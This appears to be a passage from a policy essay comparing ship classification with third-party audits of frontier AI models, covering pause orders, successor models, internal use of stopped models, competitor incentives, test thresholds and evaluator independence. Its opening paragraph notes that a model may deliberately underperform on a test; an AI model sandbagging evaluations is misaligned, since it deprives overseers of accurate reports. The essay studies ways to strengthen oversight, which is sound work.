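A ship has one hull, which keeps the same number for life, and its steel usually corrodes over years. A developer, by contrast, can copy an AI model, retrain it or use its outputs to train another. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and experts disagree on how large a change should require a new certificate. Unlike a hull, a model may also deliberately do badly on a test.

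Clause 1 will therefore cause disputes about what counts as a later model built by "the same training method". The contract could treat every new frontier model from the same developer as a successor until the evaluator agrees that it isn't one. This would stop some harmless models, but it would prevent a developer from escaping an order by renaming its model.

**Use inside the company.** A ship earns money by entering ports, where officials can inspect it, but a developer can use a stopped model for its own research while selling an older, approved one, and customers could not tell. A developer that profits mainly from internal use would also lose less than the $1.5 billion in the example. The contract should therefore ban internal use of a stopped model and give the evaluator constant access to computing records.

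Cloud providers are the closest equivalent to ports, and *Who Can Say No?* proposes that they, along with investors, insurers and customers, deal only with supervised labs. This restriction would work best against a developer that rents its computing power.

**Competitors have to stop too.** When a ship's class is withdrawn, only that ship stops, and its competitors may gain some business. A failed AI test also stops the developer's competitors, so those who would otherwise complain about a switch of evaluator have a reason to welcome a lenient one that ends the pause early.

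A contract term could largely fix this by letting each competitor ask the evaluator that issued the order to test the competitor's model for the same danger. A competitor whose model passed could resume work. The order on the failed model would remain, and the competitors that had resumed would want the evaluator to enforce it. But the term would shorten the pause for everyone else, and if the tests missed a danger, the evaluator could clear several dangerous models.

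**Disputed thresholds.** Two surveyors who measure the same steel should get similar results, and the society's rules set how much corrosion is too much. But evaluators still disagree about what makes an AI model too dangerous. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compares nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, and concludes that companies should choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standard. Tests for the most dangerous AI capabilities meet neither condition, and the paper recommends involving public bodies in them directly.

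Contract terms can shorten these disputes. They could require the evaluator to produce evidence of danger to start a pause, and the developer to produce evidence of safety to end it. Clause 4 requires the pass mark to be in writing, because a vague order would leave the most room for argument when the developer wanted to resume. The test questions could stay secret. These terms would not show that the threshold was set at the right level.

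**A handful of clients.** A large classification society classes thousands of ships and can usually do without any one owner's business. If six developers split an evaluator's costs equally, each would provide 17% of its income. Brundage and colleagues note that auditing rules elsewhere often treat getting 10% or 15% of income from one client as a threat to independence. They doubt that there are enough frontier AI companies for an evaluator to stay under such a limit, although it could also work for smaller AI companies.

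Contract terms could help a lot here. Developers could pay into a common pool a year in advance and keep paying during their 12 months' notice. In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest under a package of changes that included paying them a fixed fee from a pool. Stein and colleagues also see an advantage in having few developers, because a public body may then be able to do many of the audits itself. They estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of staff for this.

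But an evaluator also needs access to the models. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to avoid losing access, even if the developer pays them nothing. The contract could guarantee access throughout the notice period. If every developer gave notice at the same time, a reserve fund could keep the evaluator open after the year ended, but the evaluator would have no new frontier models to test.
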